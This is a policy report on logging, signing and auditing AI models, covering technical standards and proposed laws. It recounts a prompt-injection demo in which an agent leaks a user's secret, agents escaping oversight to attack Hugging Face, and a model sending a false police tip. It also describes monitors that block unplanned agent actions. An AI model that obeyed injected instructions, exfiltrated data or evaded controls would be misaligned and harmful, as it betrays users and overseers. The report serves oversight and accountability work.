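The provider can read only the records of disclosures made to it, but it might still try to keep two logs and show users the cleaner one. To prevent this, CORDE ties the model's environment to one log's public key, and the user checks both the environment and the log against that key.

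In one demonstration, a user told an agent a secret and later asked it for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the secret to another address. The agent followed the instruction and its answer gave only the opening hours, but the user could find the leak in the log.

Across 723 test tasks, keeping the records lengthened the average task from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds, or 0.44%. All 13,402 requests that reached the outside tools matched a record. The log could store about 877 records a second. The imaginary service above would write about 430 a second on average, so a single log would be close to its limit whenever traffic doubled. CORDE can spread the load by giving each customer organisation a separate log.

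CORDE records leaks but doesn't stop them, and it can't control what a recipient does with the data. It also assumes that a provider will avoid tricks such as hiding a secret in an innocent-looking message, because the evidence would stay in the log. If too many of the log's machines fail at once, users permanently lose access to the old records. They would notice the loss because a replacement log starts with a new key.

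### KNOX's attested agent runs

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a record that would let regulators check an agent's behavior before release without seeing the developer's weights. One model turns the user's request into a list of expected tool calls and the permissions they need. A second model carries them out. A monitor compares each attempted action with the list, blocks any that isn't on it, and records the action and whether it was allowed in a hash chain. Both models and the monitor run in protected hardware. The signing key never leaves that hardware, and a single attestation covers the finished chain, so regulators in several countries can check the same file independently.

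All the checks together added at most 0.42% to the running time. That figure excludes the overhead of using protected hardware, for which Duddu and colleagues cite benchmarks of under 7%.

The monitor caught every tool call that departed from the list. Rules about privacy law were harder to enforce, because another language model had to judge whether an action complied. KNOX blocked all the violations by two of the tested models but only 81.8% of those by the third, and it wrongly blocked between 4% and 10% of lawful actions. Even a trustworthy record of what KNOX blocked could therefore mislead a regulator about whether the agent obeyed the law.

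The tests used simulated tools that returned placeholder answers, and models far smaller than the leading ones. The design doesn't cover attackers with physical access to the machine, and timing or other side signals could still reveal secrets. Duddu and colleagues suggest that KNOX could contain escapes like the one in July by blocking network access, but OpenAI's agents already had no direct internet access and got out through an internal service they were allowed to use. Someone also has to specify the right steps for KNOX in advance. That suits an agent that books appointments, but not a test of whether a model can work out for itself how to break into a program.

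### Privacy, trade secrets and theft

Ansari points out that monitoring each request affects users' privacy far more directly than monitoring a training run does, and that the law on it lags behind the technology. People ask models about illnesses, debts and divorces, so a full log of their requests could harm them even if no model did anything wrong. Developers also have secrets to protect. OpenAI limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning and removed details of how it had trained and used the main model.

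Logs also attract thieves, and in July some of them were agents. METR had its AI analysts examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. By that rough count, 89 were interested in task solutions or in private records of earlier agents' runs. Such records can also contain working passwords, so the software should remove credentials before it stores anything. Deleting full text after 180 days instead of two years cuts what a single theft can expose by about three-quarters. It also destroys evidence that investigators would need if an incident took a year to surface, but the small entries would still show who did what and when.

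A hospital can go further and keep full text only for actions with outside effects, such as sending a message, changing a record or running a program. For ordinary questions it would keep only the log entry, so it could not later investigate harmful advice that a doctor read on the screen and followed.

### Why the reasons may be missing

Even a complete and accurate entry for the misdirected email may not show why the agent sent it. The agent may have confused two patients or obeyed an instruction hidden in a document, and the email would look the same in both cases. Storing the input helps to tell these cases apart, but a field for the reason may not help. In CORDE's café example, the recorded reason for sending out the secret was "execute the model-selected external tool".

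METR had much more than that, because the transcripts included the agents' written reasoning. Even so, many agents had no clear account of how attacking Hugging Face would help them. Some believed that its systems might host part of their test, and METR could not determine why they believed this. Developers should store written reasoning where they can, but investigators should treat it as the agent's own account, which may leave out what actually drove a choice.

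Part of the cause lay in training, which records of the July actions could not show. OpenAI reviewed millions of earlier runs and found that one of the training runs behind the main model had produced more and more attempts to probe forbidden systems, and that training had sometimes rewarded them. An investigator can trace behavior back to training this way only if the model digest in each log entry links to a training record that still exists.

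To answer other questions, such as whether the agents would have done something worse under different conditions, investigators need to run the model itself. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, and METR could not run it. Restricting access to a dangerous model is sensible, but the developer should keep a sealed copy of the exact weights and settings so that investigators can later repeat the situation somewhere secure.

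## Writing the technical standards

If the hospital, the medical firm and Alder's developer each designed their own record format, an investigator would need new software to follow one misdirected email through all three. A technical standard avoids this by fixing how everyone writes and checks records. It also keeps the law short, because legislators can require records that meet the standard and leave the details to engineers. But standards take a long time to write. In May 2023 the European Commission asked for standards to support the AI Act, and the one on logging is still a draft.

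### What a standard has to settle

Before a law can rely on a standard, the standard has to specify the data format, the required fields, the permitted cryptography, how to test conformity and how to update all of these.

The format matters because digests depend on the exact bytes in a file. Suppose the hospital's software writes the time before the model's name, and the firm's software writes them in the opposite order. The two entries mean the same thing but have different digests, so a checking program would report tampering where there was none. The standard therefore has to fix the order of the fields, the character encoding and the time format.

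The JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's research centre, suggests a minimum set of required fields that includes times, software versions, and users' actions and decisions. A harmonised standard is a European standard that gives those who follow it a legal presumption of compliance. The JRC points out that a document containing only recommendations cannot give this presumption, so the fields have to be compulsory.

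A standard can permit too few cryptographic methods or too many. Sharif's proposal to the IETF, the internet's main standards body, permits one digest function and one signature scheme. That makes testing easy, but a large quantum computer would break the signatures, and Sharif leaves the replacement to a later version. A standard that accepted any scheme would allow weak ones. It would be safer to name two signature schemes now and specify who may withdraw either.

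A conformity test lets engineers find mistakes before a regulator does. To test a checking program, the committee can publish sample logs, some sound and some with an entry deleted, edited or moved, and require the program to identify which are sound. Testing the logging software is harder, because a log doesn't show what is missing from it. A tester could perform 1,000 known actions and look for each one in the log. If the software lost one event in 200 at random, the tester would have a 99.3% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰). Software that lost events only during a crash would probably pass, so the tester should cause some crashes too.

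Updating the standard is easier if every entry carries the version number it follows, because verification programs can then read old entries after the rules change. The parts that will change most often, such as the list of permitted schemes, can go in a short annex that a named body may revise without reopening the rest of the standard.

### What exists for each record

| Document | Record | What it settles | Main gap | Status in December 2026 |
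|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF Model Signing | Signature | Format of the file list and its signature | Training data and history | Industry specification, in use |
| CycloneDX | Statement of provenance | How to list a model's components and ancestry | Proof that the list is true | Industry format |
| Sharif's draft | Signature and provenance | Format, fields and cryptography | Chips, hours and FLOP | Individual proposal, due to expire on 2 October |
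| ISO/IEC 24970 | Audit trail | Which events and details to log | A fixed format | Final draft |
| prEN 18229-1 | Audit trail | How a provider chooses events and storage periods | Models outside high-risk systems | Draft, sent out for comment in May |
| EN 18286 | None directly | A company's quality procedures | Any record format | Harmonised standard since 14 October |

Standards for signing models are the furthest along. Sharif objects that OpenSSF's signatures cover only stored files, and that CycloneDX describes a model's ancestry without cryptographic proof. A developer can partly fix the second problem by putting the CycloneDX file in the model's folder before signing, so that one signature covers both. The file could still misstate the model's ancestry, but replacing it later would invalidate the signature. Sharif's draft covers the whole chain but has no official standing. Anyone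 can submit such a draft, drafts expire within six months, and the IETF considers it inappropriate to cite them except as work in progress.

The two logging documents are meant to work together. The standards specialist Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international bodies ISO and IEC write the technical base, and the European body CEN adapts it to EU law. This division of work follows a 1991 agreement meant to prevent duplication.

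ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft that went to an international ballot, lists events that should trigger a log entry, including software errors, possible attacks, users' requests and human interventions. Its sample data structure is in an annex that nobody has to follow. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) confirms that the draft imposes no fixed schema, so the hospital and the firm could both comply and still be unable to combine their logs. According to the draft's introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. That is a good reason to leave the choice of events open, but it does not justify leaving the timestamp format open too.

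The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, requires the provider to identify what could go wrong and log accordingly. If the harm would be irreversible, the provider has to keep the log until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. If Alder Clinic recommended a drug that damaged a patient's kidneys, and doctors discovered this three years later, the two-year storage period suggested earlier would be too short. The draft also counts the absence of an expected change as an event, which would cover an approval that never arrived.

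The European draft defines integrity as accuracy and completeness, while Zhao treats integrity and completeness as separate, which could confuse readers. An auditor who checked only a hash chain would overclaim, under the European definition, by reporting that the log had integrity.

None of the six documents defines a compute log. CEN mentions changes in processor use as an example of an event, and ISO/IEC includes a clause on logging model development for audits. Sharif's sample records come closest, because they give the number of weights (1.8 trillion in the example) and training tokens (1.2 trillion). Training takes about six operations per weight per token if the model uses all its weights for every token, so an auditor could estimate 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But the estimate would miss repeated passes through the data and all later training. A standard for compute logs would have to specify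 whether recalculated operations count, what utilisation to assume when there is no good evidence, and how several sites should name a shared run.

The European programme has a wider gap. The JRC notes that the Commission's request covers high-risk systems but excludes the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. The logging standards would therefore apply to Alder Clinic if the law classed it as high-risk, but not to Alder's training or its use by the developer's own staff. Records of that training and internal use matter most if dangerous capabilities appear before release.

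### How long Europe has taken

CEN and its sister body CENELEC set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission requested the standards two years later, more than a year before the AI Act became law. Skadden's *EU Standardization Supporting the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) gives the original target as 30 April 2025 and predicts a delay to the end of that year. Smith later reported that the standards were due in August 2025 but would arrive in 2026.

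| | EN 18286 (quality management) | ISO/IEC 24970 (logging) | prEN 18229-1 (logging) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft goes out for comment | 30 October 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 28 May 2026 |
| Next vote closes | 11 June 2026 | 10 February 2026 | Still to come |
| Publication | 12 July 2026 | Final draft since spring 2026 | Planned for 30 May 2027 |
| Legal effect in the EU | 14 October 2026 | Mainly through prEN 18229-1 | Still to come |

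EN 18286 was the first standard finished, as CEN-CENELEC announced in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*. It came 38 months after the request and more than 14 months after the original target. It took another three months to gain legal effect, because the Commission has to assess a standard and cite it in the EU's Official Journal, a step Digital Policy Alert dates to 14 October. ISO and IEC registered their logging project in March 2024, and DIN's German project page, *Artificial intelligence*, still lists the European version as a final draft. If CEN keeps to its plan for prEN 18229-1, Europe will have its logging standard four years after the request.

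The JRC blames much of the delay on disagreement about what new standards to write and what each should cover. International committees had mostly worked on risks to the organisations that use AI, while the AI Act is about risks to people, which limited how much of their work Europe could reuse. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith also attributes the delay to disputes among hundreds of experts over working methods, participation rules and governance.

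Work on each document also has to wait for work on others. The European logging draft relies on ISO/IEC 24970, EN 18286 and a separate draft on risk management. CEN's catalogue shows that the logging draft was due to go out for comment in February 2025, but it went out more than 15 months late.

AI standards may not take unusually long to write. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates that standard to 18 November 2026, about 25 months after the EU adopted the Cyber Resilience Act, its law on the security of digital products. EN 18286 also appeared about 25 months after the EU adopted the AI Act. These are only two cases, but anyone planning a law that depends on a new formal standard should allow at least three years from the first request.

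### How late standards postponed the law

The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for some and a year later for the rest. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, moved both dates.

| High-risk systems | Old date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
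| AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as some medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The regulation's preamble lists several reasons for the delay: late standards, late guidance, late "common specifications" (technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself) and national authorities that did not yet exist. A faster committee alone might therefore not have kept the original date. The change came late for companies that had to prepare. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the first duties would have applied, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

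The new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. EN 18286 took about eight and a half months from the start of its comment period to publication, and three more to gain legal effect. At that pace, prEN 18229-1 would gain legal effect in May 2027, more than six months before the first duties begin. Under CEN's plan, if the Commission's part again takes three months, it would do so around 1 September, leaving companies three months to adapt their systems. If it is delayed by more than those three months, the duties will begin without it, or legislators will face pressure to postpone them again.

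A legislature can reduce this risk by writing a default into the law. If no standard is ready on the start date, companies would have to keep a short list of fields in any documented format and deposit digests with an outside party. Records in different formats would be inconvenient to combine, but investigators would have them. If the requirement is postponed instead, many of the records for those 16 months may never be created.

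### Faster routes

Formal consensus is one of several ways to get a standard. The times below are rough estimates except the first, which comes from the European case.

| Route | First usable version | What it loses | Who tends to dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal consensus | Three to four years | Speed | Organisations that can pay experts for years |
| Industry specification, adopted formally later | About a year | A say for customers and the public | The companies that write it |
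| Government profile of existing standards | Three to nine months | Acceptance abroad | Officials and the firms they consult |
| Reference implementation | Weeks to months | Any formal vote | The people who maintain the code |

Industry groups can work quickly. OpenSSF's signing format had a stable version in April 2025, before EN 18286 had even gone out for comment. A formal body could now vote on the finished text, which would give it some of the legitimacy it lacks. But changing the text at that stage would break products already in use, so members would feel pressure to approve whatever the first companies chose. Formal bodies also ask participants to disclose relevant patents, and a smaller industry group needs a similar rule to prevent a member from demanding royalties later.

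A government profile is a short document that picks options from existing standards. For example, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could specify OpenSSF's format for weights, two of NIST's signature schemes, the required fields from ISO/IEC 24970 and a single timestamp format. American agencies could then require suppliers to follow the profile. Other countries might reject a profile they didn't help write, although one built mostly from international standards would be easier to accept. The European Commission's common specifications are the nearest equivalent, and their lateness shows that officials can be slow too.

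A reference implementation is working software that others copy. It exposes practical problems early, but its accidental features can become de facto requirements. If the first logging program rounded every time to the nearest second, other programs might come to depend on that, even though nobody had decided that a second was precise enough. A published list of intended behaviours, with tests, would help users tell design choices from accidents.

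The best route to a standard depends on the type of record. Signatures are ready for a government profile now. Audit trails are nearly ready, but their profile would have to add the fixed format that ISO/IEC 24970 leaves out. There is too little existing work on compute logs to base a profile on, so two or three developers and a cloud provider should publish a working logger, have an auditor spend six months trying to make it log incorrectly, and write the specification from what they learn. Formal committees can then take up all three and replace early choices in later numbered versions.

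### Who does the drafting

Committee work favours organisations with money. If an expert spends one day a week on a standard for 38 months, at €800 a day, the total is about 165 days, or €132,000. A large AI company could easily afford five such experts, while a patients' group might struggle to afford one. The companies also know most about how the systems work, so a committee without them would write a worse standard. But the companies may leave out records that would embarrass them.

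Some outside groups take part, though commenting on a draft gives a group less influence than writing it. JTC 21 has 17 partner or liaison organisations that can comment, including trade unions and equality bodies, as Smith notes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

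Critics want the process to be more open. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained about the transparency and inclusiveness of the drafting to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission for more transparency (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission had already proposed a new standardisation law in October, which aims to speed up the work and give smaller companies more of a say, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology.

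Wider participation can slow the work, since every new participant may raise objections that take time to settle. Paying consumer and patient groups for their experts' time would help them take part from the first draft, when changes are easiest to make. Free access to drafts would also help. CEN's catalogue offers the logging draft for sale, and a small group may not want to buy a document just to find out whether it should object.

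## Turning the standards into legal duties

Companies can ignore a standard until a law, a contract or an insurer makes them follow it, and a vague law may not be enough. Suppose a law required hospitals' AI systems to have "appropriate records". After the misdirected email, the hospital could blame the medical firm, which could blame Alder's developer, and each could argue that it wasn't named in the law.

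### What a mandate has to state

1. Who keeps the record. A developer can sign weights and log training. A cloud provider can countersign the chip-hours, and a chip maker can register each chip it sells. A model host such as Hugging Face can check signatures when someone uploads a model, and a deployer such as the hospital can log what the model does.
2. Which record they owe, and which version of which standard it has to meet.
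3. Who receives the record, or holds its digest.
4. The date on which the duty starts.
5. Who checks the record, and what access they have.
6. The penalty for a missing record and for a false one.

Legislators often set penalties too low. If a developer gains $50 million by hiding a training run, and regulators discover one hidden run in ten, the fine must exceed $500 million to make hiding runs unprofitable on average. The penalty for a missing record should be as large as the penalty for a false one, or a developer in trouble will delete the log. Courts can help by presuming that a record lost without good reason would have counted against the developer.

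### Current laws, bills and the White House accord

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Who is bound | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Commission can enforce it since 2 August | Developers that put models on the EU market | "Without undue delay", if the model carries systemic risk | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
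| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Much the same developers | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, introduced in July | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP, in three tiers | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation per day |
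| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill, introduced in June | Developers of models that the Commerce Department would define | Seven days | $2 million |
| Chip Security Act | Bill, introduced in May 2025 | Exporters of advanced chips | Promptly, if a chip goes astray | Existing export-control penalties |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September | Six companies, voluntarily | None | None |

None of the seven requires a developer to sign its weights or keep an authenticated compute log. What they require instead is looser:

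| Instrument | Origin of the weights | Computing | Use and actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation | A total and the training time, in a document | Automatic logs, for high-risk systems only |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Published reports on new models | Nothing | Incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act | Published reports on new models | Nothing | Incident reports and audit papers |
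| AI Incident Reporting Act | Nothing | Nothing | Incident reports |
| Chip Security Act | Nothing | The location of exported chips | Nothing |
| White House accord | Nothing | Nothing | Monitoring, in whatever form the company chooses |

The EU AI Act goes furthest. A developer has to tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training compute has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can demand the documentation, test the model itself and restrict its sale. It can also fine a developer that answers a request with false information. But a developer can meet the documentation duty with its own figure for training compute, unverified by a chip or an outsider.

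The Act's logging duties for high-risk systems, which the EU has postponed to December 2027 at the earliest, have a different weakness. They require logs to be kept for only six months. A patient who noticed an injury from Alder Clinic's advice after seven months might find that the hospital had lawfully deleted the log.

The two state laws mostly require developers to publish safety policies and report incidents. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced on 25 June according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), would add a federal reporting duty. The bill would cover attempts by a model to evade control or resist being shut down, according to InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026), and the Commerce Department would have 48 hours to pass the most serious reports to Congress. The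 Chip Security Act would reveal where an exported chip is, but not what it is being used to train.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House accord, which President Trump called "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the companies already follow several of these practices. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and their outside auditors could start asking for sealed logs now. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) includes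 a quotation saying it may "make sense to codify these steps" later.

Voluntary federal guidance from October goes further than the accord. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA want developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, preserve evidence and reconstruct what their agents did. The guidance also covers near-misses, and it defines a "control incident" roughly as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's controls. Congress could base a legal duty to keep audit trails largely on this guidance, although it covers training and testing rather than ordinary use.

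### Why a reporting deadline needs a log behind it

Anthropic disclosed in October that one of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during a test. The model sent the tip in July, Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police were notified in early October. A 72-hour reporting deadline would have done little to shorten the two months before Anthropic noticed, because such deadlines usually start when the developer learns of the incident. To shorten that delay, a law has to require developers to keep logs and search them, perhaps weekly, for actions that affected anyone outside the company.

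Reporting duties also give companies a reason not to look closely for problems. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor can learn from a candid report exactly what the company knew and when. Draft legislation that a House Democrat released in October would make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Complete records would then be more useful to victims, but keeping them would expose companies to more legal risk. A reasonable compromise is to bar plaintiffs from using the report in court but let them obtain the underlying logs, which the company would have to keep anyway.

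### The FRONTIER Act in detail

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed of the federal bills. Its tiers depend on revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Reports on new models and on incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration |
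| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

A developer has to meet both conditions to enter a higher tier, so one that had spent $8 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. The duties also apply only to models above 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic said in December, Faisal reports, that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than that. The bill would not cover those models even if it covered Anthropic itself.

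The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but never lower them. The bill requires the department to consider improvements in training efficiency, yet those improvements are a reason to lower the FLOP threshold. This is probably the bill's worst flaw, because the law would cover a smaller share of dangerous models each year, and only Congress could correct it.

Developers would have to keep audit reports for as long as a covered model is deployed and for five years afterwards. The largest developers would also have to keep the supporting papers for their assessments for at least five years. Auditors would have access to all the records they reasonably need, but this would not help if developers had not kept compute logs.

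The same problem would affect the bill's emergency powers. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million a day for disobedience. By default, the order would also cover further-trained, compressed or merged versions of the model, and later models trained substantially on its outputs. Officials would need to identify these models, but the bill requires no parent digests or other records of ancestry. The order would also bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone knowingly acting with them, so an unrelated person who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

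Most of the duties would take effect slowly. If Congress enacted the bill on 1 March 2027, safety frameworks would be due a year later. If the department then licensed its first verification organisation on 1 December 2027, the largest developers would have until 1 December 2028 to hire one. That organisation's first report might not arrive until June 2029, more than a year after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

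The bill may not get that far. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as referred to two House committees, with no action since 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, adds that new legislation must survive a veto from an administration that wants light regulation. Anyone planning for 2027 should assume that no federal statute will require these records in time.

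### Levers that need no new statute

A government can put these duties into its contracts. An agency that buys a model could require signed weights, the developer's compute log and an audit trail of the agency's use. In the United States, a contractor that knowingly supplied a false record to get paid could owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act, a stronger deterrent than most AI-specific penalties. But contracts don't bind a developer that never sells to the government.

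Export licences can impose duties on foreign data centres. Before allowing a sale of advanced chips, the Commerce Department could require the buyer to keep a compute log, deposit its digests abroad and admit inspectors. These conditions would cover only new chips, and a buyer who disliked them might turn to a Chinese supplier.

Cloud companies could put similar terms in their contracts with large customers. At the speed of Alder's chips, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about seven million chip-hours. A contract could require any customer who passes a tenth of that, 700,000 chip-hours, to name its training runs and let the provider countersign the log. These terms wouldn't cover developers that own their data centres, and a provider that acted alone might lose customers to one with looser terms. The largest providers would probably need to adopt the terms together, with advice from competition authorities.

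Insurers can charge less to developers that keep good records. Suppose a developer buys $100 million of cover and the insurer estimates a 2% chance each year of paying all of it, an expected cost of $2 million. If audit trails helped the developer catch problems early and cut the chance to 1.6%, the insurer's expected cost would fall by $400,000 a year, and it could pass on some of the saving through a lower premium. Insurers don't yet have the data to justify such figures, though Hoefer expects them to learn from incident reports which controls reduce risk. This incentive is weak for the largest disasters, because the losses could exceed anything an insurer would agree to cover.

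Purchasing is the best place to start. An agency can change its contract terms within months, and even the FRONTIER Act would leave states free to set rules for the AI they buy.

### Models that never leave the company

A law that applies only when a developer sells a model would miss much of the danger. The models in the July attack on Hugging Face were unreleased. The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so a company could use a powerful model internally for months with few duties. SB 53 requires large developers to send California summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months, and the FRONTIER Act would do the same at the federal level.

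Summaries are useful, but the developer chooses what goes into them. An auditor could check them only by comparing them with a compute log and an audit trail of internal use, so the law should require both records from the start.

### Open-weight developers without a legal presence

The EU AI Act requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU. It exempts most open-weight developers unless their models carry systemic risk. A company with European customers will usually comply, but an anonymous group that publishes weights and sells nothing has little reason to.

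A law could still require large repositories to label unsigned models, show the parent model's digest where the publisher supplies one, and act on notices of withdrawn versions. Publishers could move to file-sharing networks, where such a rule would be almost impossible to enforce, but most ordinary users and businesses would stay with the large repositories.

Legal duties can also apply to deployers. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for independent incident reporting for open models and agents as well as for the largest models. It cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Such a worm would fall outside the FRONTIER Act's definition of an incident if its model took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A hospital or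 bank that runs an open-weight agent should therefore have to keep an audit trail whatever the size of the model, at least for actions with effects outside the organization.

### Training in another country

If a duty depends on where the chips are, a developer can avoid it by renting chips elsewhere. The EU instead regulates the sale, so a model trained in Texas or Abu Dhabi needs the same documentation as one trained in Paris. A country can also make its own companies responsible for runs by their foreign subsidiaries. Neither rule covers a foreign company that trains a model abroad and uses it only there. Only export conditions or an international agreement would help in that case.

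Countries should accept each other's logs where the formats and checks match. Otherwise a developer with customers in ten countries might face ten inspections of the same training run, each giving inspectors access to the developer's secrets.

### State and federal rules

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that supporters of the FRONTIER Act want one set of national rules instead of a patchwork of state rules. The patchwork is growing, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* mentions another frontier safety bill that passed in Illinois. Some of the differences hardly matter, since a developer that reports every incident within New York's 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. Incompatible log formats would be much more expensive, because engineers would have to build and test a separate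 system for each state.

The bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. A state duty to disclose compute logs might fall within the ban even though no federal duty would replace it. The ban has no delayed start date, but the department would have 180 days to set up its reporting channel. If courts decided that the ban covered existing laws, California could lose its incident reports for six months before the federal ones began. The word "new" might protect existing laws, but the bill doesn't make that clear.

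Mollenkamp of CQ-Roll Call reported that an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, limited its ban on state laws to three years. The FRONTIER Act has no such limit. Congress could fix most of this problem by overriding a state duty only once an equivalent federal duty is in force.

### The case against mandates

Record-keeping has fixed costs, which weigh more on small companies. If signatures and logs cost $200,000 a year, that is 10% of revenue for a company that earns $2 million but 0.004% for one that earns $5 billion. Large companies also have lawyers to influence the rules and staff to comply with them. A mandate meant to restrain large companies could therefore protect them from smaller competitors.

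Strict rules might also drive work abroad. A developer that wants American or European customers can't avoid a duty that applies to sales, but it could move its internal research or release its models later in the stricter market. Either way, the regulating country would lose some jobs and influence, and the moved research would be harder to inspect.

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act reply that its duties increase with size and that its strictest ones would affect only a handful of companies. The bill also gives a developer that enters a higher tier 90 days to meet most of the new duties. This delay works for a safety policy, which a company can write at any time, but not for a compute log, because the training run that made the developer important may be over by the time it qualifies.

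Legislators should therefore require the basic records from the start and phase in inspection and disclosure. Small developers could use free logging software, and regulators could waive penalties for honest mistakes in the first year. The compute floor proposed earlier would exempt university projects and small start-ups from keeping the compute log. It would also exempt some small models that turn out to be dangerous, but logging every student project would cost more, and most of those logs would go unread.

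### A model clause

A legislature can enact the stricter duties in advance and have them take effect only when a trigger is met. Officials then don't need a new vote during an emergency, and developers can prepare. The clause below uses a few of the triggers discussed earlier. Under it, Alder's developer would have had to notify the agency before training began, because the planned run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP exceeded the limit in paragraph 3(a). The clause doesn't give the agency power to stop a model, and the developer keeps the full text of users' requests.

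1. A developer that plans a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP must log its computing from the first day, sign the weights on the day training ends, and keep an audit trail of every use on its own systems, including use by its staff. A developer that only adapts another model must sign the result, name the parent by its digest and log its own training.
2. The developer must follow the standards that the agency lists, or use any documented format until the agency lists one. It must deposit a digest of each log with an approved outside body every day. It must keep audit-trail entries for at least two years, and the other records for as long as it uses or offers the model and five years afterwards.
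3. The duties in paragraph 4 begin when (a) a developer plans a run above 10²⁵ FLOP, or (b) the developer or an approved tester finds that a model could help cause severe harm, or cannot rule this out.
4. The developer must notify the agency before the run in 3(a) begins, or within three days of the finding in 3(b), and give an approved auditor access to its logs from then on. After a finding under 3(b), it must also limit the model to named users and record their requests in full.
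5. A developer may ask the agency to lift the duties in paragraph 4. The agency must decide within 30 days and publish its reasons. Paragraphs 1 and 2 continue to apply.
6. For a missing or false record, the agency may fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly revenue or of its yearly spending on AI, whichever is higher. It may not fine a developer for an honest mistake that the developer reports within 30 days of finding it.
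7. The agency must review the figure in 3(a) every six months. The figure falls by 40% at each review unless the agency publishes a decision to set another. This clause expires after five years unless the legislature renews it.

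## Moving deployed systems to the new requirements

When the new duties start, hospitals, banks and cloud companies will already be running many unsigned models on chips that no outsider can meter. They can't switch everything off and begin again, so they will have to convert systems while people are using them. Many of the problems will be routine, such as an expired certificate or a supplier that no longer exists.

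### The order of work

1. List every model, every copy of it and every chip.
2. Sort the list by how much harm a system could do and how easily someone can change it.
3. From a fixed date, sign and log everything new.
4. Check the older systems in warning mode, which records failures but blocks nothing.
5. Refuse to run whatever still lacks a signature or a log.

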